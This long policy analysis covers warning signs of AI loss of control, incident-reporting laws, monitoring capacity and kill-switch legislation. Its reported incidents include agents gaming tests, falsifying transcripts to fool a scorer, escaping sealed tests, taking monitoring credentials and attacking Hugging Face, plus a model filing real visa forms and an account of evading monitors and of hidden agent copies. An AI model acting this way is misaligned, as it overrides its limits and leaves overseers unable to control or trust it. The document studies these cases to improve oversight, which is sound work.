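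The most hopeful argument is that people would lose control of AI in steps they could observe. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines loss of control as the point at which operators can no longer prevent or constrain a model's unwanted actions. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that a model might first withhold information, then actively mislead people, then act against their intentions. Such behaviour tends to appear in research before products. She and two co-authors therefore propose five levels of severity, modelled on the "indications and warning" systems that intelligence agencies use. People can still reverse the problem at level 3, but at level 4 they may be losing that ability, and the system may be concealing what it does.

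The signals at OpenAI support this view quite well, growing from a stray file in the spring to an attack on another company in July. An analyst with a list of levels might have seen the trend. But the steps need not come in IST's order. Some of the agents were already falsifying records in July, when OpenAI could still shut them down. The Q&A calls losing control too gradually for anyone to notice the most dangerous scenario, and in the incidents recorded so far, noticing has been the harder part.

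*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people might also gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back, without a single decisive event. That would resemble Instagram's effect on teenagers more than a blackout, and analysts would need to survey who still makes decisions rather than rely on alarms.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, agrees that the build-up has been visible so far but doubts that it will stay visible. Six months before the attack on Hugging Face, the typical publicly known case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July more than a thousand agents co-operated on long projects to defeat a scorer. Cotra considers this more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full takeover. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a hidden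 group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could recruit newer models and disable the monitoring meant to find it, while the company handed over more of its own research to AI. The July agents left plain evidence because they were trying to fool a scorer, not people. The attack may be the last clear warning, because later agents that wanted to fool people could hide far better.

The July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, which is some evidence for this. But they never disguised their written reasoning, and they tampered with records in small, obvious trials. XZ Utils shows that a side effect can expose even a patient and skilled attacker.

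"More than halfway" is a judgement, because nobody has a scale for the distance. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit. Cotra's forecast about hidden copies at least has a date. If companies find such a group in 2027, she will have been right about the ability and partly wrong about the concealment. If they find none, the group could either not exist or be well hidden.

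Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the bleakest view. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", meaning by superintelligence an AI far more capable than any human. They argue that a system with the goal of taking over, if clever enough to succeed, would also be clever enough to behave well until it could win. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and the survivors might draw the wrong lesson from it, for instance that the answer is a smarter AI. They also argue that danger does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

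No past accident can test this claim, since it concerns a system that does not exist. Its weak point is the step from weaker systems to one that can win. Some systems would presumably misjudge their chances, try too early and fail in public. OpenAI's July agents certainly did not wait. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people dismiss such failures, and that developers train away the visible misbehaviour without understanding its cause. They contrast this with NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA traced the probable fault to particular wires and pipes, and later flew safely to the Moon. OpenAI's repair in July supports the contrast, since it closed one route to the internet but left others for the agents to find.

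The claim that people ignore warnings is easier to check, and the evidence for it is mixed. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes twelve events or kinds of event from the history of other technologies, ten of which contributed to a significant change in policy. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, for example, led to a global treaty within two years. The COVID-19 pandemic, which may have started with a laboratory leak, did not produce major new limits on risky virus research, a case that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize. AI Impacts chose events that activists had used to press for change, so its list is biased towards warnings that worked, just as accident inquiries are biased towards warnings that failed. Even when warnings worked, people sometimes acted against the wrong technology. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet it helped turn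 Europe against them.

The three positions agree that today's systems give signs of trouble, but differ on whether those signs will keep appearing as the systems improve. The older cases are a poor guide to this, because the warning available in them depended on faults that the systems could not conceal. If a system can conceal its faults, the 45 days before the attack on Hugging Face may be closer to the longest warning people can expect than to a typical one.

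## What the intervals imply for detection and reporting rules

OpenAI's agents accessed the internet without permission on 26 May and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. That left OpenAI more than six weeks, plenty of time to tell a government about the problem, but no law clearly required it to. The newest laws set shorter reporting deadlines than California's, but a deadline applies only once an event meets the law's definition of what a company must report.

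### Who must report, and how fast

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI break-outs, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers under the law's definition were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

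New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. It allows 72 hours for reporting, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has the same limit, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

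Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications with the State Department during a test. The model had to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form online and submitted that instead, 20 times between May and August. After the disclosure, in October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Its statement called this an obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

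Australia is planning its own law. OpenAI had taken a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox.

Another federal rule would put the reporting duty on victims that operate critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), they would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, and CISA planned to finalize the rule in September. It was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

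| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| White House demand | No stated penalty | Immediately |
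| US rule for critical infrastructure | Not final | 72 hours, or 24 for ransom payments |

### The deadlines on OpenAI's timeline

The table shows when each report would have been due if a law had made OpenAI's main signals reportable on the day staff noticed them. The agents first compromised Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Signal | 24 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
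| Alert about probing, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Control of Artifactory, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| Alert that ended the tests, 19 July | 20 July | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

For the alert of 27 June, New York's 72-hour limit would have produced a report eleven days before the attack, and California's 15-day limit would have produced one a day after it. The choice of which event must be reported matters more than the deadline. Cutting the limit from 15 days to three brings the report forward by 12 days, while making the internet access of 26 May reportable, instead of waiting for the June alert, brings it forward by 32.

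A report also helps prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. The on-call staff in June had the logs and still advised that the test could continue. A state official relying on a report would have known much less. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, a report under the RAISE Act only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Sixteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear regulator received a report describing the dangerous sequence of events but did not pick it out from thousands of others.

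Early reports are more likely to help other companies. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It might have started seven weeks sooner if it had received a notice in early June that agents were escaping from tests, but someone would have had to pass that notice on. California law allows officials to send incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government but does not require them to. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report to the legislature on such incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Developers may learn something from an annual report, but it is far too slow to serve as a warning.

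None of these deadlines would help with the faster accidents. The median available warning across the earlier cases was about eight hours, a third of the shortest fixed deadline.

The laws also don't shorten the detection lag, because a company cannot report what it has not found. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. A 72-hour rule might have shortened the delay by a few days. It could even make detection slightly worse by discouraging companies from searching their old records, since they would have to report what they found. A reporting law therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

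### Why the attack may not have counted

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Three of the four parts of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident require harm: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

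The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception doesn't have to cause harm, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. New York's final law has the same wording, which IRMI reproduces.

OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their own actions. California's exception for tests arguably did not apply, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deceiving OpenAI. Someone would still have had to decide whether faking a transcript to fool an automatic scorer made a disaster with fifty deaths materially more likely. Investigators found the faked transcripts only after the attack. On 27 June, staff knew about probing and a message board, neither of which California's definition mentions.

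An earlier version of the RAISE Act came closer. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, and its examples included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The 72 hours began as soon as a developer had facts supporting a reasonable belief that such an incident had occurred. National Law Review lists another example, the critical failure of technical controls. Agents getting onto the internet from a sealed sandbox would have fitted both examples, although a company could have disputed whether that suggested critical harm. New York's governor had approved the bill on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the narrower definition replaced the old one in March 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents first got out. (Neither version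 would have been in force that summer.)

European law is less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

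OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A court may eventually settle what the definition covers. But lawyers still disagreed about it three months after the attack, even with OpenAI's technical report available, so the definition would have been little use to an engineer on call in June.

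### Near misses and internal tests

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Voluntary guidance from US federal standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies already contains definitions that would cover much of this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set, whether or not outsiders are harmed. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

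By that definition, the internet access on 26 May was probably a full incident, and the stray note on 12 May asking other agents for a file might have been a near miss. The definition could also gain some legal force, because New York's new office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would keep near misses out of mandatory reporting and prefers that information about precursors be shared voluntarily. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it argues that broad triggers would generate so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. It adds that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then, and that requiring reports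 does not give anyone the capacity to act on them.

The worry about volume is reasonable, and it is a reason to define a near miss narrowly. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, so a rule that made every flag reportable would produce more than five million reports a year from one company. Reporting only the roughly 50 transcripts that its staff read each week would still produce about 2,600 a year. Escapes by AI agents from sealed tests are a narrow enough category, since OpenAI's staff noticed only a handful between May and July.

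The case for relying on voluntary sharing is weaker. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did not start its search until the public announcement in July 2026, whatever OpenAI had shared under the agreement that spring. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

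Reporting rules can easily meet the objection about deadlines by asking for the facts first and the explanation later. The EU code already separates an initial report from fuller ones. OpenAI has apologised for finishing its internal investigation of the Medicare breach before sharing preliminary findings with Australia.

Companies would still have a reason not to report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what engineers knew and when, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. California's *SB 53* removes part of that risk by exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law. GovAI suggests going further by testing "safe harbor" arrangements for companies that report early. Aviation rules similarly require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame. Testing these arrangements first is sensible, because too generous a safe harbor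 would let a company escape the consequences of negligence by reporting it promptly.

Another of GovAI's proposals might have shortened the July attack's aftermath by most of a week. It wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent is whose. Hugging Face shut the agents out on about 13 July without knowing whose they were. If their traffic had identified its owner, Hugging Face could have telephoned OpenAI six days before OpenAI's alarm went off. (Agents that steal other people's credentials might remove an identifier too, unless something outside their control attached it.)

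Rules aimed at frontier developers will miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act misses the risks of agents built on smaller models because it defines its scope by the computing power and money used in training. They also note that developers of openly available models can't easily observe what other people do with them. The August attack on print servers used an openly available model. Its developer had nothing to report, so the first report could only have come from a victim or a security firm.

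### Escalating before harm, and adding small harms together

A near-miss rule that looks at events one at a time can still overlook a series of minor ones. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed criteria to deal with this and tried them on ten incidents. Their test applies eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does some existing exclusion apply, such as military use?
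3. Has a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have its weights leaked, or has its developer lost control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it need more than one country?
7. Would irreversible damage in one country affect others?
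8. If harm was narrowly avoided, did the event reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The third criterion copies the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. The fourth comes from EU financial regulation, which requires firms to count related computer failures together.

Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", meaning that they needed an international response. Two were rated "alert", a lower level for sharing information, and three were rated "discard". Grouping changed the result for sexual and other non-consensual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, which produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rated the images together at 4 or 5. This result depends partly on judgement, and they report that the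 deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any single category under the scale's own numerical descriptions.

At OpenAI, the fourth criterion would have linked the notes, the internet access, the probing and the seizure of the server, because all of them ran through Artifactory. Instead, different staff handled them as separate problems. The third criterion might have applied as early as May, depending on whether an agent loose on the internet for a few hours counts as a loss of control.

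The ten incidents cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would raise, because all ten were already known to be worth studying. A fairer trial would add a few hundred harmless anomalies and count how many the criteria escalated. The criteria also miss relevant cases. One of the three discarded cases is labeled "Failed escalation of credible risk signal", which would also describe OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker well.

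Gomez and colleagues propose setting tolerances for harms that don't occur as distinct events, such as the effect of chatbots or social media on mental health. A bank expects some fraud every week and investigates when losses exceed a set level. A chatbot company could likewise track the share of users who show signs of a crisis and report an abnormal rise.

Large companies could do this very precisely. Suppose 500,000 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users show such signs. If users are independent of one another, chance alone would move that number by about 700 from week to week (the square root of 500,000). A rise of one percent, or 5,000 people, would be about seven times as large. But the count would also jump whenever the company changed its detection software, or when a celebrity's death led many people to talk about suicide. Companies would also have to agree on what to count, and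 so far OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures for different things.

### What the October guidance asks for

The federal guidance is mainly about preventing and catching incidents. It is the government's most detailed advice on securing the environments in which companies test models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Many of its recommendations correspond to something that went wrong at OpenAI in July:

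| Recommendation | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use each test system once and restrict communication between agents | Agents left messages for later agents on a shared server |
| Route any network access through a monitored gateway | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory |
| Expect agents to find and exploit flaws often | Staff repaired one flaw, and agents found another |
| Secure the monitors themselves | Agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool |
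| Verify containment before restarting | OpenAI restarted on 7 July, and agents were out by 00:06 the next day |

The guidance also asks developers to set severity scores in advance, run drills, keep logs that agents can't tamper with, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. A staffed channel would have let Hugging Face report the problem, but only if it had known which company to contact.

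The close match is good evidence that the measures would hinder a repeat of the July incident. It is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may not involve a package server. For that reason, the most useful recommendation is probably the most general one, which is to write down the response to defined situations in advance and have software enforce it. A breach of containment would then stop a test without anyone having to decide that it is serious.

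All of this is voluntary. OpenAI now says, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that governments should enact safety and security requirements and make developers secure the systems they control. Some of the methods also need work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among its future projects. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that companies that can't see how far an AI incident extends may have to suspend far more than they need to.

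### Fifty transcripts a week

When companies monitor AI on this scale, people can read very few of the transcripts themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the safety lab Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week. Software filters these and AI summarizes them before people read about 50, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, people read about one in every one to two million overall. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions were sent for review.

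Reading every flag at Anthropic would be expensive but possible. At ten minutes per flag, Anthropic would need about 420 full-time reviewers, far fewer than the 21,600 needed to review the flags from a crude detector of suicidal ChatGPT users. But ten minutes is optimistic, given the length of the transcripts from OpenAI's agents. At an hour per flag, Anthropic would need about 2,500 reviewers, and more as the number of agents grew.

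With so few human readers, nearly everything depends on the filter. Suppose ten of the week's 100,000 flags come from one serious incident. If people read 50 flags at random, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is about 0.5 percent. If the filter gives each of the ten a 30 percent chance of reaching a person, it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

or 97 percent, as long as the filter's mistakes are independent. They may well not be. The model that read transcripts for METR's investigators sometimes adopted the agents' viewpoint, and an error of that kind could hide all ten at once.

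Anthropic could measure this by having people read a random sample of the flags that the filter sets aside. If they read n flags and find none that are serious, they can be 95 percent confident that the true share of serious flags is below about 3/n. Reading 200 a week would take one person about 33 hours at ten minutes each. After 50 weeks without finding a serious flag, the upper limit would be 3 in 10,000, or about 30 missed transcripts a week. A small incident could still go unnoticed at that rate, and Anthropic would probably have changed both the filter and the monitored models during those 50 weeks.

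## What the intervals imply for emergency plans

Once a filter has sent the right transcript to a person, that person still has to respond, and what they can usefully do depends on how much time is left before harm. The available warning in the earlier cases ranged from none to five years, so no single kind of plan would suit them all.

### Who can act in seconds, days or years

| Time available | What can work | Case that shows it | Cost of acting wrongly |
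|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | A limit that people set beforehand and software enforces | Slammer, 2003 | Mispriced funds, as in the trading halts of August 2015 |
| Hours to days | A named person who can stop the system without further approval | OpenAI's agents, 19 July 2026 | For a test, some computing time |
| Months to years | A duty to answer warnings | Facebook in Myanmar | Staff time and perhaps needless repairs, as before 2000 |

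Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so people had to decide beforehand what to measure and where to set the limit. For agents in a sealed test, this decision is unusually easy because they should make no internet connections. A program that stopped the run at the first connection might have ended OpenAI's trouble on 26 May. For agents that are supposed to use the internet, a company would have to measure something less clear-cut, such as how many accounts an agent logs in to, and ordinary work would sometimes exceed the limit.

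Automatic limits can also do harm when many trip at once, as in the trading halts of August 2015. If hospitals and banks come to depend on AI agents, a company that stops all its agents because a few have misbehaved could cause a worse failure than the one it prevents.

With hours or days of warning, people can look at the evidence before they act, but they waste much of that time if they then need approval from somebody more senior. OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July. Its revised rules give staff about an hour to rule out a serious problem or pause the work. Under that limit, the tests would have ended at about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read 956 stored secrets.

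The weakness of these rules is that staff can mistakenly rule out a real problem, as they did on 27 June. An automatic stop at the first forbidden connection would not depend on their judgement.

The less a pause costs, the more freely a company should let employees order one. Suppose a break-in would cost $50 million and a pause would prevent it. If pausing a test costs $100,000, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 500. If pausing a public service costs $20 million, the chance has to be above 40 percent. It would make sense to let any on-call engineer pause a test, but to ask for a second opinion before pausing a product that millions of people use.

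When a warning comes months before the harm, the usual problem is that nobody has to reply to it. Callan, Schissler and Madden all warned Facebook, which did not have to answer any of them. A duty to answer would make a company state in writing, by a set date, whether it accepts a warning, what it will do and who decided. NHS England made this kind of demand on the day of WannaCry, with a midnight deadline, but it would have been far more useful eight weeks earlier. Companies might respond with form letters, but even a form letter with a name on it would show who had the warning and when.

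### What the published plans assume

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation rules, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. They note that detection currently depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

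An emergency plan that starts when the developer notices an incident would have started eight days late at OpenAI and months late at Anthropic in 2026. Somani and colleagues allow for late detection, warning that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

RAND's "Day After" exercises give players no warning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players spend two hours as the US president's senior security advisers. They first face a huge cyberattack that nobody can attribute. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computers. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also said the United States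 had no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

The game's timing was realistic. Hugging Face also needed about a week to learn whose agents had attacked it, though it realised sooner than the players did that the attackers were AI agents. But the game opens with the attack, so it cannot show whether officials would have acted on the signs that came six weeks before. A better test of this would open with a dozen ambiguous reports, most of them harmless, and record which ones the players followed up.

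The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out the warning levels that go with IST's view that people would lose control gradually. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and taking resources without permission. The levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
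| 2 | Isolated incidents in products, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across products or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm at scale |

This scale would have given poor warning if applied to OpenAI alone. The escapes of May and June happened in training and tests, so they would have rated level 1, or level 2 if several escapes count as several findings. The July attack had most of the features of level 4. The trend in between was clear, but the scale would not have shown it because its lower levels depend on whether an agent is working in a test or a product. A scale based on what the agents had reached would have risen in May, in June and again in early July.

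The institute also ran two tabletop exercises and concluded that there was a "very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences of losing control. If so, officials may be slow to understand a report even when it reaches them in time.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses to accidents and to an AI that is working to undermine human control. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly. For an AI that is undermining control, he recommends escalating steps, each needing more senior approval and staying in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. The first steps isolate single systems, and later ones shut down data centres and networks. In the last step, governments would cut off power and production,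 which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He would rarely let a circuit breaker trigger this step automatically, because a false alarm could cause the same disruption.

Two of his points fit the earlier cases well. He wants circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system. When FirstEnergy's alarm program failed in 2003, the grid instead kept running and its operators were left uninformed. He also warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, as happened when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026.

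His division between accidents and adversaries is harder to apply. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control, so the incident looks like an accident that calls for a quick reset. But when staff closed one route, the agents found another, as an adversary would. A responder who had to classify the incident before choosing a response could easily misclassify it.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and says the response should work even where they are poor. A circuit breaker could do that, but it is much less plausible for the ladder, because someone has to be sure enough of the danger to approve each step, and he concedes that reaching certainty may take time.

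China's Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks. The law was designed for natural disasters, industrial accidents, epidemics and public disorder, and in many of these an office can see trouble coming and report it to higher authorities. WannaCry followed this sequence, since NHS Digital had a warning to pass on, but the first sign of trouble in the CrowdStrike crash was the harm itself.

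### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would give the government a specific power to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to cut off individual users. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

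A company would have 15 days to report any of four events:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

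If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these events had occurred, he or she could order anything from an account suspension to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Only the event involving deaths or damage requires harm to have already occurred, so in principle an order could come early enough to prevent some harm.

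The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's also began in tests. A lawyer could argue that agents on the open internet had left the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the attack, so the sponsors probably did not know about OpenAI's part when they wrote the exclusion.

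The clause about unintended goals is too broad. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work. Companies would have to report every such case or decide privately which ones count.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill does specify who would decide and lists what they could turn off, but it is much vaguer about when they should. A shutdown order also could not recall a model that people have already downloaded, such as the one behind the attack on print servers in August.

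A shutdown could also cut off services that depend on the model. This danger is more ordinary than the science-fiction scenarios to which the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill. The bill requires the department to consider this danger when writing the rules. One option in the bill is to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

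In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-ranking post, which may help the bill's chances in the new Congress. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had planned a similar measure, but senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," which fairly describes a legislature with negative recognised warning.

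### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government had already forced a frontier model offline in June 2026 without any such law. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

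At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government acted quickly, issuing the order within three days of the model's release. Of the fourteen earlier cases where the available warning time is known, six gave more than three days. The other eight gave 15 hours or less, hardly enough time for a government to learn of the problem, consult and issue an order.

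It is less clear that the order was right. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but it names the models, so other people could check. If Anthropic is right, stopping Fable 5 barely limited attackers, because they could get almost the same help elsewhere, and the order was close to a false alarm.

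CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that the suspension hurt the people who defend computer systems. Some disruption also continued after the suspension ended, because Anthropic's new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, flags harmless coding requests more often.

Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless" and wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party. Such tests might at least have given the two sides an agreed set of facts. The Kill Switch Act would add a process in which a company could petition against an order within 48 hours and the department would have five days to reply. If the department didn't reply, the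 petition would count as refused. The company could also go to court. Petitioning the department would not put the order on hold, so a mistaken shutdown could still last for weeks.

### Early access and deliberate delay

Companies can also create warning time by limiting who gets a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. By late May about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

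The flaws were easier to find than to patch. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws in them. By 22 May it had reported 530, and the projects had patched 75 of those, or 14 percent. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. To patch 3,900 flaws in six months, the projects would have to patch 150 a week, twice the total they had patched by 22 May.

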